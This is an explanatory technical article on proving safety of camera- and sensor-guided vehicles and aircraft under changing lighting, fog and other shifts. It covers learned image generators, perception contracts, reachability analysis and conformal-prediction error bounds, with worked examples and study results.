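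The colour result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark, whose network has attention layers. In a separate test limited to ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only ten with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, however, with distance estimates off by 0.17 metres on average, compared with 0.38 metres for the simpler one.

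### How many cells depend on the camera

The equations of motion show that many of these cells would have the same result whatever the camera recorded. In each step of 0.05 seconds,

distance′ = distance − 0.05 × speed
speed′ = speed − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40u),

where u is the braking command, from 0 to 1. The car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even when the controller doesn't brake. From 10 metres per second it stops in about 20 metres without braking and in about 6.6 metres with full braking. The images can affect whether it crashes only if the obstacle is between those two distances.

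By these equations, 3,776 of the 10,000 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes. Backward analysis verified almost the same number on the grey images, 3,774, so those proofs probably needed no information about the images. The 3,774 cells include all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had verified.

About 3,300 more cells contain a state from which even full braking is too late. Safety depends on the controller in the remaining 2,900, and the new program decided all of them for the grey images.

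On the colour images, the program decided over 80% of all cells, but this figure includes the easy cells, which need no braking. If all 3,776 of those are among the 4,677 verified cells, only 901 of the proofs depended on the images. Another 1,825 cells are undecided, so in that case the program has verified about a third of the cells where the images matter and no simulation crashed.

### Image variation or environmental shift

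Latent variables do not always represent a shift in the environment. Katz and colleagues included theirs to cover the aircraft's position along the runway, which changes how much of each centreline dash is visible. All their training images came from one 200-metre stretch, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. Their proof therefore covers ordinary variation between images, but not the difference between bright and dark conditions that Watson and colleagues measured. They also reduced the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits.

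The grey braking generator has four latent variables with no physical meaning. During training, each was drawn from a standard normal distribution, but both verification studies limit them to ±0.01. All four would fall within those limits in about 4 of every billion random draws. The grey result has no undecided cells, but it probably covers little more than one typical image at each distance.

The sun's altitude, by contrast, is a shift parameter θ with a measurable range. The proof covers every altitude from 0° to 90°, but only to the extent that the generator reproduces the effects of altitude. It does not cover night. Clouds, fog and the sun's compass direction are not inputs.

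In the training data, the sun's altitude stays fixed throughout each drive, but the proof allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds. The verifier may therefore fail to prove safety for cells that are safe in any real daylight. If a simulated crash depends on such a jump, the program may even mark a safe cell as unsafe.

Making the parameter part of the vehicle's state would prevent these jumps, as with the light level in the taxiing calculation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for the strength of a car's brakes and its deceleration without braking, both of which stay constant during a run. For a fixed fog density θ, the extra equation would be θ′ = θ. For fog that changes slowly, θ′ could be any value within a set distance of θ.

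Fog density would also have to be an input to the generator. Engineers would need training images with recorded fog densities, taken at many distances because fog hides a distant car more than a near one. They would have to check the generated images separately at each density, since good average quality could mask poor images of thick fog.

Each starting cell would cover a range of fog densities as well as distances and speeds. Ten bands of density would turn 10,000 cells into 100,000. At the grey benchmark's average time per cell, the analysis would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. Geng and colleagues also found that extra dimensions make verification harder. Their best method left 56% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds when the braking model had four state variables.

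Some closed-loop proofs already cover image parameters such as contrast and blur. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Waite and colleagues, gives a proof for Mountain Car that covers every contrast setting from 0.3 to 2, where 1 is the original image. That proof needed 816 pieces, averaging 13 hours each, and a similar proof for blur needed 2,057 pieces. The images are simple drawn scenes of only 20 by 30 pixels, so fog on a road would be considerably harder to verify.

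Leaving out a generator's latent variables makes proofs easier but removes the variation among images of the same state. The generator of Geng and colleagues takes only the vehicle's state as input, so it produces one image per state. On four control problems, a generator with two latent variables gave ranges for the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those without latent variables. Even without them, the generator and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. A proof with Geng and colleagues' generator covers only the appearance it learned for each state, and they warn that it may perform poorly under large changes in lighting.

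### The gap between generated and real images

These proofs, like those about single images, apply to a real vehicle only as far as the generator's images match those from its camera. Katz and colleagues test the match by finding the closest image the generator can produce to each training image, with the state fixed and the latent variables free to vary. The test revealed that one generator left out large sections of the centreline dashes. It measures whether the set of generated images is large enough for a proof, but it can't detect a condition that is also missing from the training images.

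Akinwande and colleagues compare each simulator image with one generated image of the same state. They use structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Their colour generator scores 0.823, and the earlier one scores 0.489. Part of this advantage may come from the sun's altitude, which only the new generator takes as input. The grey generator, the only one for which the program decided every cell, scores 0.449.

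Images with similar pixels can still lead to different behaviour, so Geng and colleagues also train the generator to make the controller's actions on generated images match its actions on real ones. When they gave this goal 100 times as much weight as the image error, the image error rose to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its value without the goal, but the vehicle still followed almost the same path. They note that such a generator fits the controller rather than the camera. Engineers who replaced the controller would have to check the generator again.

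The proof does not account for any of these measured differences. A verifier could do so by including every image within some distance of a generated one, but this would loosen the bounds again. Katz and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues calculate the image from the geometry of a computer-drawn scene instead of using a learned generator. They divide space into regions from which a drone's camera captures exactly the same image, so the controller gives the same command throughout each region. Their basic method works in scenes of around 100 triangles. The scene and its colours are fixed, so the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting or differences between the drawn scene and the real world. They cite an earlier study in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on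 a real track.

Waite and colleagues had data from real crashes for their second example, a one-tenth-scale race car that steers with a laser scanner. An idealised sensor model calculates the distance to the walls along 21 laser rays. Earlier research had proved 12 controllers safe with this model, but on the physical car all 12 crashed in at least some runs, and two crashed in every run. Shiny surfaces had reflected some of the rays away, so the scanner registered gaps where there were walls.

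They therefore add a noise model to the idealised one. It is a classifier that predicts, from the car's position and the ideal scan, which rays will be lost, and sets those rays to the scanner's maximum range. They use a classifier because an ordinary generator's output changes continuously, so it can't produce a sudden gap without also producing every distance in between.

They trained the classifier on all 115 real runs, so none were left for a separate test. As a check, they compared how often each controller drove safely in reality and in simulation with the noise model. For the version used in the proof, the two rates differ by about 15 percentage points on average. The largest difference is for a controller that was safe in 40% of real runs and 88% of simulated ones.

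They then added a network that restores the missing walls, and proved that one controller takes a right-hand turn safely from any starting point in a range 20 centimetres wide. Without the extra network, that controller had been safe in 90% of its real runs. They left testing the verified system on the physical car to future work.

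## Aircraft landing: finding the range of conditions in which a system is safe

The closed-loop methods described so far fix a range of conditions and try to prove the vehicle safe throughout it. If the vehicle is unsafe in one part of the range, the attempt fails and may provide little information about the rest. In 2023, Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote a program that searches for a safe range instead. It starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and removes parts of it until it can show that a camera-guided aircraft stays on its approach path under the remaining conditions.

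The method relies on perception contracts, the error bounds introduced at the start. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, by Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, introduced the term. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares a contract to knowing that a speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds, regardless of how the speedometer works.

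### A contract in one dimension

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of its planned height. Let x be its deviation in metres and e the error in the estimate of x. As in the previous section, the controller corrects half the estimated deviation at each step, so the next deviation is 0.5x − 0.5e. If |x| ≤ 5 and |e| ≤ r, the size of the next deviation is at most 2.5 + 0.5r, which is no more than 5 as long as r ≤ 5. The contract is therefore |e| ≤ 5, and an aircraft that starts within 5 metres of its planned height stays within that range while the contract holds.

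A real approach corridor narrows towards the runway. If its half-width w shrinks by a fifth at each step, the condition becomes 0.5w + 0.5r ≤ 0.8w, or r ≤ 0.6w. The error can be up to 12 metres where the half-width is 20 metres, but only up to 3 metres where the half-width is 5 metres. A single error bound for the whole approach would be too strict far from the runway or too loose close to it.

In general, a contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. The two tasks described at the start are to verify *conformance* and *correctness*. Conformance means that the perception system's estimate lies in M(x) for every state x and every condition in the range. Correctness means that the aircraft stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

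Engineers can build the set from a safety requirement or from observed errors. For a lane-keeping car, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, calculated the largest set of estimates that keeps the car in its lane, then measured how often the network's estimates fell inside it. The landing study makes the set wide enough to cover the observed errors, then checks whether the aircraft is safe with errors that large. If it isn't, the range of conditions has to shrink.

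### How the program narrows the range

The program receives a set of starting states, a range of conditions, the safety requirement and a nominal condition in which the aircraft can land safely. It then works as follows:

1. It samples states and conditions, runs the actual perception code on the resulting images, and fits a contract. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, a later paper from the same group, describe this step in detail. One regression gives the centre of M(x), and a second gives a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples.
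2. It calculates, for each moment of the flight, a set containing every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates could lie anywhere in the contract. This is reachability analysis.
3. It compares these sets with the corridor. If they stay inside throughout, the starting states pass. If at some moment the whole set lies outside, the program stops and returns those starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
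4. If a set lies partly outside, the program splits the starting states into two smaller groups, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, fits a new contract to what remains, and returns to step 2.

Splitting the states helps because a smaller starting set gives tighter bounds on where the aircraft can go. Removing conditions helps because the remaining errors are smaller, so the contract is narrower.

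If the error in the 5-metre corridor example is at most 2 + 10(1 − θ) metres at light level θ, for θ from 0.2 to 1, the contract has to allow 10 metres over the whole range, and the proof fails. If the program removes the darkest 0.2 each round, the bound falls to 8, then 6, then 4 metres, and the proof succeeds for θ from 0.8 to 1. The true limit is 0.7, so the program has also discarded the safe conditions between 0.7 and 0.8. A smaller step would keep more of them but take more rounds.

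### An aircraft and a racing drone

The Illinois researchers tried the method on simulated versions of two flight systems. The first is a fixed-wing aircraft with six state variables (three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed). A neural network called U-Net finds key points on the runway in a camera image. A standard geometric calculation then compares their positions in the image with their known positions on the ground to estimate every variable except speed. The planned approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. If the aircraft leaves a sequence of shrinking boxes around this path, it has to abandon the landing and go around.

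The second system is a quadrotor drone that flies through a series of gates. Its 12 state variables are its position, its three angles and the rates at which these change. Its perception system is a particle filter, which keeps many estimates of the drone's position and gives more weight to those that match the latest image. The researchers rendered the images with a learned 3D model of their laboratory, in which they could vary the fog and light.

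| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Ambient light, 0.2 to 1.2 | Fog, 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy) |
| Second condition | Sun angle, −0.1 to 0.6 radians | Ambient light, −1 (dark) to 0 (bright) |
| Target share of estimates in the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Samples | 40,000 | At least 5,756 |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Share of samples in the final contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
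| Safe test flights inside the region found | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe test flights outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The aircraft's region has a more complicated shape than the drone's, which is roughly a ball around clear air and full light. The program removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch with light between 0.95 and 1.1, close to the nominal 1.0, and a sun angle between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees). Glare there made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. But at the same sun angles, the aircraft could land with light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

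A rule such as "ambient light of at least 0.6" would therefore permit the dangerous glare and forbid some safe landings. An engineer who varied one quantity at a time from the nominal condition would also miss the glare if the tests at full light stopped below a sun angle of 0.25.

The result covers only starting positions in a small box, 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, with the pitch known to within about a tenth of a degree and a speed of almost exactly 10 metres per second, far slower than an airliner. When the researchers enlarged the box to 30 by 10 by 40 metres, the program returned a counterexample after splitting the states five times and shrinking the conditions eight times. All 30 test flights from those states and conditions broke the requirement.

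For comparison, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines the positions that a vision-based landing system for commercial airports should handle. At 2.3 kilometres from the runway threshold, its approach cone is about 240 metres wide and 155 metres high. Filling that cross-section would take more than 900 boxes of 10 by 4 metres.

### The proof and the samples

The program proves that if every estimate lies in the contract, an aircraft that starts in the box stays in the corridor under every condition in the region. This holds even if the light changes during the approach, as long as it stays in the region, because the contract allows the estimates for all those conditions at every step. The proof also depends on the equations of motion being right.

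Whether the estimates do lie in the contract is a matter of sampling. Hsieh and colleagues explain why. Nobody knows exactly how the environment affects a camera image, so "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the sensor. The researchers instead use Hoeffding's inequality. To show with 99.9% confidence that the true share of conforming estimates is no more than one percentage point below the measured share, they need

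n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

samples, which they rounded up to 40,000. The measured 92.4% then supports the claim that at least 90% of estimates conform.

The proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, but only 98.6% of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 test landings in the region did. This is a large shortfall because each landing produced about 1,000 estimates. If each estimate independently had a 98.6% chance of conforming, all 1,000 would conform in only about one landing in a million. Yet all 30 landings were safe, and only one left the set of states the program had calculated. The aircraft can evidently tolerate some estimates outside the contract, but the proof doesn't account for this tolerance. The test landings are separate evidence of safety, and 30 successes alone rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

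Engineers could close most of this gap with more data. If the chance of any non-conforming estimate during a landing is to be at most 1%, no more than one estimate in 100,000 may fall outside the contract. Engineers could show this with 99.9% confidence by testing about 690,000 fresh samples and finding no exceptions, provided the samples resemble images from real approaches. They would probably have to widen the contract to get this result, and the program might then have to remove more conditions.

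The 90% is also an average over the region. Suppose half of the estimates conform in a tenth of the region, and 97% conform in the rest. The average is still 92%, although the contract is nearly useless in that tenth. The statistical bound covers only the average, which is partly why 40,000 samples were enough for two continuous parameters. In the earlier calculation, a uniform grid over one parameter needed 8.2 million images, but it would have limited the error at every light level. The researchers plotted conformance for each small patch of conditions, which would help to find a weak spot, but their bound doesn't apply to individual patches.

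A smaller statistical problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but the program fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. The effect is probably slight with 40,000 samples and simple curves, and measuring conformance on a second set of samples would remove it.

Because the drone's particle filter uses earlier images, the same position can produce different estimates depending on how the drone got there. A contract, however, depends only on the current state, so the researchers sampled along the planned path. If the drone flew a different course through the same positions, they would need new samples.

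### When the search is certain to end

The researchers prove that their program always finishes with either a safe region or a genuine counterexample if three assumptions hold. The perception system must conform fully to each contract. The system must satisfy or break the requirement by some margin, so that a tiny change in the flight path doesn't change whether the requirement is met. And as the range of conditions shrinks towards the nominal one, the contracts must *converge*, meaning that M(x) narrows to the single estimate the perception system gives in state x under the nominal condition.

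Convergence would fail if the estimates jumped as soon as conditions moved away from nominal, for example because the network lost a key point. Every contract would then have to include both the normal estimates and the bad ones, however small the range became. The researchers checked for this by fitting contracts after zero, three and six rounds of shrinking. Each contract lay inside the one before it, and the share of conforming samples rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%. This is consistent with convergence, but six rounds can't establish a limit.

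Even a successful search may return a very small region, since the theorem only promises that it contains the nominal condition.

A more serious limit, which the paper acknowledges, is that these properties make sense only if the distribution used for sampling "remains the same under deployed conditions". The method handles shifts within the measured range of light and sun angle, but assumes that nothing else changes. If the samples show a dry runway and the aircraft meets a wet one, the 90% no longer applies, even with the light at its nominal value. The distribution can also change without any new kind of image appearing. In the invented example, if landings at a particular airport mostly take place in the weakest tenth of the region, half of the estimates will fall outside the contract.

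### From a corridor to a stable approach

Li and colleagues replace the corridor with a stronger requirement, that the aircraft's deviation from the planned path keeps shrinking. They measure the deviation with a Lyapunov function, whose value is large far from the path and small close to it. They must then prove that this value falls for every permitted estimate the controller could receive.

In the one-dimensional example, the deviation x is sure to shrink only while the error e is smaller than x. An aircraft exactly on its path would need a perfect estimate to stay there. With errors of up to r, one can prove only that the deviation shrinks to about r. Li and colleagues therefore require only that the aircraft come within 3.6 metres of the planned path, a tolerance they take from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

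They tested this version on simulated images with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. The program found a region of stable operation in both tests. The Google Earth images show real airports, but a setting from 0 to 0.4 controls the snow, so the result for those images depends on how closely the simulated snow resembles snow on a runway.

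### Correcting estimates during the journey

A contract can't serve directly as a warning system during a flight, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(x) requires knowing the aircraft's true state x. If the aircraft knew x, it wouldn't need the estimate. Miao and colleagues instead start with an estimate y and consider the set of true states that could have produced it, called the *preimage* of the contract.

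Suppose a car's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead is always within 20% of the true distance. If the estimate is 24 metres, the true distance lies between 20 metres (24/1.2) and 30 metres (24/0.8). The controller acts as if the true distance were 20 metres. In fog, the errors grow and this range, called the preimage of the estimate, widens, so the car automatically becomes more cautious.

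Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two assumptions. The true state must always lie in the preimage, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in every less risky one. Braking usually meets the second assumption, but steering may not, because a car at the left edge of its lane and a car at the right edge are at equal risk but need opposite commands. If the preimage includes both edges, choosing one "riskiest" state could make the car less safe.

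They learned the preimages from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The tests combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three steering controllers, making 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the neural networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, the success of the correction depended heavily on the controller:

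| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric rule | 15 | 15 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |

All three controllers received corrections from the same learned preimages, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on held-out data. The differences between controllers suggest that some tolerate errors in the preimage better than others, or that some steer the car into states where such errors are more common. Of the 12 remaining failures, four occurred in the heaviest fog and rain, one at the next level and four at the level after that, so failures didn't consistently increase with the severity of the weather.

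*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, a 2023 paper on a similar idea, uses the set of possible states to decide whether to measure again. A quadcopter estimates the position of a landing pad and, if the uncertainty is too large, takes a second, more accurate measurement before descending. In ten trials it landed precisely, while a version that relied only on the first estimate landed far from the pad. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover to take a second measurement, but it can abort the landing and make another approach.

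### A certified region as an operating limit

Aviation engineers already specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of allowing flights only between 10 am and 2 pm. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European aviation regulator's framework offers only limited guidance on translating such operational assumptions into requirements for a neural network. The region found by the Illinois program could help with this translation, because it connects the permitted conditions to a requirement on the whole aircraft.

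Such a region would be most useful for weather. Bougacha and colleagues specify the geometry of the approach in detail but restrict the weather to optimal conditions, partly because some of their image sources can't show night or bad weather. Their system also finds the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them, so the same kind of search could work on it, using images from a flight simulator.

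An operating limit on θ is useful only if someone can tell whether θ is within it. Torens and Gupta list monitoring environmental conditions during operation as mandatory. The time and the runway's direction are enough to calculate the sun's angle, but not to tell whether a cloud is hiding the sun. Measuring ambient light requires a sensor, and engineers would have to convert the simulator's scale of 0.2 to 1.2 into the sensor's units. For fog, many airports measure visibility beside the runway, but visibility may be worse along the approach.

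As in the taxiing calculation, the limit needs a margin for sensor error. Here the margin also has to surround any holes in the region, such as the patch of glare.

The margin must also allow for changes during the approach. At 10 metres per second, the last 2.3 kilometres take almost four minutes, long enough for the sun to emerge from behind a cloud and cause glare. The aircraft then has to go around, and a late warning could leave too little time to do so, as with the late visibility alerts in cars. The aircraft must also be able to go around without relying on the camera affected by the glare.

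The perception system might help to estimate θ. The network that Miao and colleagues trained predicts the weather as well as the car's state, but they discard the weather prediction when the car is running. The network's only inputs are estimates of heading, lane position and distance, which contain little information about fog. A network that took the whole image as input could do better, but its errors might be largest in the conditions it is supposed to detect. An independent light or visibility sensor avoids this problem, although it measures only the quantities that engineers thought to include in θ.

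## Bounding the distance between calibration and deployment data

The methods so far each assume a particular kind of shift, such as darkness, haze or a change in the sun's angle, and their proofs no longer apply if something else changes. Another approach assumes only that the data a vehicle encounters in use lie within a stated statistical distance, ε, of the calibration data, the held-out data on which engineers measured the model's errors. The guarantee then covers every shift within that distance, discrete or continuous. It relies on conformal prediction, which one of the shields described earlier also uses, to turn a list of past errors into a bound on the next one.

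### A bound from 100 errors

Suppose engineers photograph a taxiway from 100 known positions, run the network on the images, and sort its errors from smallest to largest. They then run it on one more image taken under the same conditions. If all the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. It is therefore no larger than the 81st smallest calibration error with probability 81/101, or 80.2%. If that calibration error is 0.6 metres, the new error is at most 0.6 metres with probability at least 80%.

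In general, for K calibration errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the error in position

(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If this position is greater than K, there are too few errors to give a bound. A bound requires at least four errors for a target of 80%, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for complex systems because it requires no model of the network and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

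The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. A bound's true coverage, the share of new errors it contains, varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points for sets of 100 errors and about 1.5 for sets of 700. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own bound covers at least 80% of new errors can use a formula from Lindemann and colleagues. With 100 calibration errors, the formula sets the bound at the 94th smallest error instead of the 81st.

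### Correcting for a shift

If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ε, the probability of any event differs between them by at most ε. Coverage can therefore fall by at most ε, so if the error is at most 0.6 metres with probability q under the calibration distribution, it stays within that limit with probability at least q − ε in deployment.

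To keep 80% coverage after a shift of up to 0.129, engineers need a bound that covers 92.9% of errors under the calibration conditions. Allowing for the finite number of errors, the position becomes

(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

With 100 errors this is 101 × 0.929 = 93.8, so they use the 94th smallest. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general formula that also works for other measures of distance and reduces to this rule for total variation.

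For a target of 80%, the correction has these effects:

| Largest shift, ε | Position among 100 errors | Fewest errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81st | 4 |
| 0.05 | 86th | 6 |
| 0.129 | 94th | 14 |
| 0.19 | 100th | 99 |
| 0.20 or more | No bound | No number is enough |

The method cannot guarantee a bound once ε reaches the permitted failure rate, which is 0.2 here. A larger shift could make more than a fifth of the errors arbitrarily large, and then no finite bound would cover 80% of them. At exactly 0.2, the bound would have to cover every error possible under the calibration conditions, and no finite sample is sure to contain the largest.

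TaxiNet's heading accuracy is 0.37 lower in the dark than in bright light, so the bright and dark error distributions are at least 0.37 apart. Engineers who calibrated in bright light could not use this correction to get a bound for darkness at any target of 63% or more, however many bright images they collected.

### Testing the correction on a simulated aircraft

Lindemann and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated F-16. The experiment uses no camera, and the program has the aircraft's exact past states. The learned component is a neural network that predicts the rest of a 150-step flight after the first 80 steps. The aircraft must stay above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. The error is how much the network overestimates the flight's safety margin.

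Calibration flights started at an average of 1,000 feet and 650 feet per second, and the shifted test flights at an average of 998 feet and 651 feet per second. Both had standard deviations of 10 feet and 5 feet per second. Lindemann and colleagues used samples to estimate the distance between the two distributions at about 0.129. They ran the experiment 500 times with a target of 80%, using 700 calibration flights and 200 test flights each time. The correction moved the bound from the 561st smallest error to the 652nd.

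Coverage was below 80% without the correction and above 80% with it. Lindemann and colleagues plot these results as histograms without reporting averages. They also tried a second method, which bounds the error in each predicted state and then assumes the worst case. Its coverage exceeded 80% with or without the correction, because the worst-case assumption already made it conservative.

If the starting altitude and speed are the only random inputs, the exact distance can be computed from their normal distributions. It is 0.112, so the estimate of 0.129 was slightly conservative. But even a tiny change of 2 feet in altitude and 1 foot per second in speed uses up more than half of the 20% failure allowance. With a 95% target, the allowance would be only 5%, and there would be no bound.

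Total variation can be large for a harmless change because it ignores how far the outcomes move. If every error were exactly 0.10 metres in the calibration data and exactly 0.11 metres in deployment, the distance would be 1, the maximum. Lindemann and colleagues mention versions of the correction based on other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far values move.

The distance also depends on whether engineers measure it between flights or between prediction errors. The errors are calculated from the flights, so their distributions can't be further apart than those of the flights, but they may be much closer. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, each altitude reading contains random noise, whose standard deviation rises from 3 to 3.5 feet after calibration. Over 106 readings, the two distributions of whole flights are about 0.74 apart, by direct calculation.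 The distributions of prediction errors are about 0.142 apart, which is small enough for a target of 80%. In their tests, only the corrected bound met that target.

### Where the value of ε comes from

To estimate the distance between error distributions, engineers need errors measured under deployment conditions. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. After calibration, the range of starting positions for the box shifts by one centimetre in each horizontal direction. They took 800 runs from before the shift and 800 from after, fitted a smooth curve to each set of errors, and measured the area between the curves. Half of this area is the total variation distance, which was 0.051 for their more accurate method.

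However, an engineer with 800 runs from the deployment conditions doesn't need the correction. Calibrating directly on those runs, with the 641st smallest error as the bound, would give 80% coverage there. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε only to validate their algorithms, and they suggest treating it as a tuning parameter in practice. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to swarms of drones, where the shift may be one drone that does not follow the common control strategy. The paper also describes ε as "often not exactly known beforehand".

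If ε is a tuning parameter, the guarantee holds only if the actual shift is within ε. The designer can compare designs by how large a shift each tolerates, but cannot tell whether the fog on a given night is within that limit. To say which fog densities a given ε covers, engineers would also need a limit on how fast the error distribution changes with density, as in the taxiing calculation. Peper and colleagues' Bayesian validation does not assume a limit on the shift, but it needs labelled data from the new environment.

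Lindemann and colleagues describe two other corrections that don't use ε. One, weighted conformal prediction, applies when the mix of inputs changes but the errors for each kind of input do not. If dusk images make up 10% of the calibration data and 40% of the images in use, the method gives each dusk error more weight. Engineers must know how the frequencies change and have calibration data from every condition that will occur.

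Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the bound during operation. It raises its coverage target after an error exceeds the bound and lowers it slightly after an error falls within the bound. This works for any shift, but it guarantees the desired coverage only as a long-run average. It also requires the true error soon after each estimate, which a vehicle that relies on its camera for its position usually can't measure.

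### Error bounds that depend on the vehicle's position

A single error bound is wasteful if the network is accurate in some positions and poor in others. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and compute a bound for each. They then use these bounds in a closed-loop proof:

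1. For each calibration run, they record the largest error in each region the vehicle passes through. This gives one number per run and region, so they don't have to treat successive images as independent.
2. They apply conformal prediction to these numbers to get a bound ηᵢ for region i, with a permitted failure rate αᵢ. The rates add up to 5%, so all the bounds hold throughout a run with a probability of at least 95%.
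3. A program called Verisig calculates every state the vehicle could reach at each step if its estimate could be wrong by anything up to ηᵢ in region i. The real vehicle stays within these sets with a probability of at least 95%.

A search program sets the boundaries between regions. It prioritises tight bounds at the start of a run, because early errors enlarge all later sets, and in places the vehicle visits often.

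Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car from the usual start, at rest near the bottom of the valley. They used 2,000 runs of 90 steps to choose the regions and bounds, and another 2,000 to measure coverage. The last row of the table shows an earlier method whose bounds depend on the time step instead of the car's position:

| Bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Hours to verify | Coverage |
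|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 116 | 95.1% |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 107 | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 256 | 95.2% |
| By time step | 5.51 | 48 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the sets of possible states are 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the calculation takes about five times as long. This is partly because Verisig has to track each part of a set separately when the set crosses a boundary between regions. The results give the size of the sets, not a probability that the car reaches the hilltop.

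In the second test, a simulated one-tenth-scale race car took a corner using a laser scanner. With nine regions, the proven minimum clearance from the walls was 20.95 centimetres, compared with 19.99 for the best time-based bounds. The car always steers fully left or fully right, so the number of possible paths grows quickly. Merging similar paths until no more than 25 remained at each step cut the verification time from 212 hours to 49, but reduced the proven clearance to 9 centimetres.

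### Whether the 95% survives a shift

Geng and colleagues describe the Mountain Car experiment as a test under distribution shift because they blurred the images and the network had not trained on blurred ones. But the calibration and test runs both contain this blur, and conformal prediction requires the data in use to resemble the calibration data, not the training data. The guarantee therefore covers this amount of blur, but it would lapse under heavier blur or a control-based shift, such as a replaced controller.

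Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, so a shift of size ε lowers the probability that the car stays within the calculated sets by at most ε. If the distributions of whole runs before and after a shift were 0.129 apart, the existing proof would still guarantee a probability of at least 82.1%, with no new calculation. Keeping the guarantee at 95% would require wider bounds, and would be impossible once ε reached 0.05.

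In a closed loop, though, small differences at each step can add up to a large distance between the distributions of runs. By the overlap argument in the taxiing calculation, a distance of 0.01 between the network's output distributions at each step can grow to 0.60 over 90 steps. The guarantee would then fall from 95% to 35%. A useful guarantee for long runs therefore requires either a very small shift at each step or a bound that accounts for the vehicle's ability to recover.

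### Average coverage and coverage in each condition

Conformal coverage, like the share of estimates that satisfied the landing contract, is an average, so it can be much lower under some conditions than it is overall. If a fifth of the images show fog, a bound with 80% coverage overall might contain 95% of the errors in clear air and only 20% of those in fog.

Engineers can calibrate each condition separately if the list of conditions is finite. If they collect 100 errors in clear air and 100 in fog, the 81st smallest error in each set gives a bound with 80% coverage in that condition. If the aircraft can't detect which condition it is in, it can always use the larger bound.

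Calibrating separately for every value on a continuum doesn't work. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Engineers can divide fog into bands, for example visibilities from 100 to 200 metres, but the 80% coverage is then an average over the band and may not hold at its foggier end. Some methods widen the bound when an input looks difficult, which often makes coverage more even, but they still guarantee only the average.

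The correction for ε has the same limitation. In one case, engineers can work out ε in advance. If weather records show fog on at most 5% of landings at an airport, and the other 95% match the calibration data, the combined distribution is within 0.05 of the calibration distribution, even if the network fails completely in fog. A bound at the 86th smallest of 100 errors then covers at least 80% of errors over the year, however dense the fog is. But this works only because fog is rare. The bound could fail on every foggy landing, so it guarantees nothing for a flight that takes place entirely in fog.

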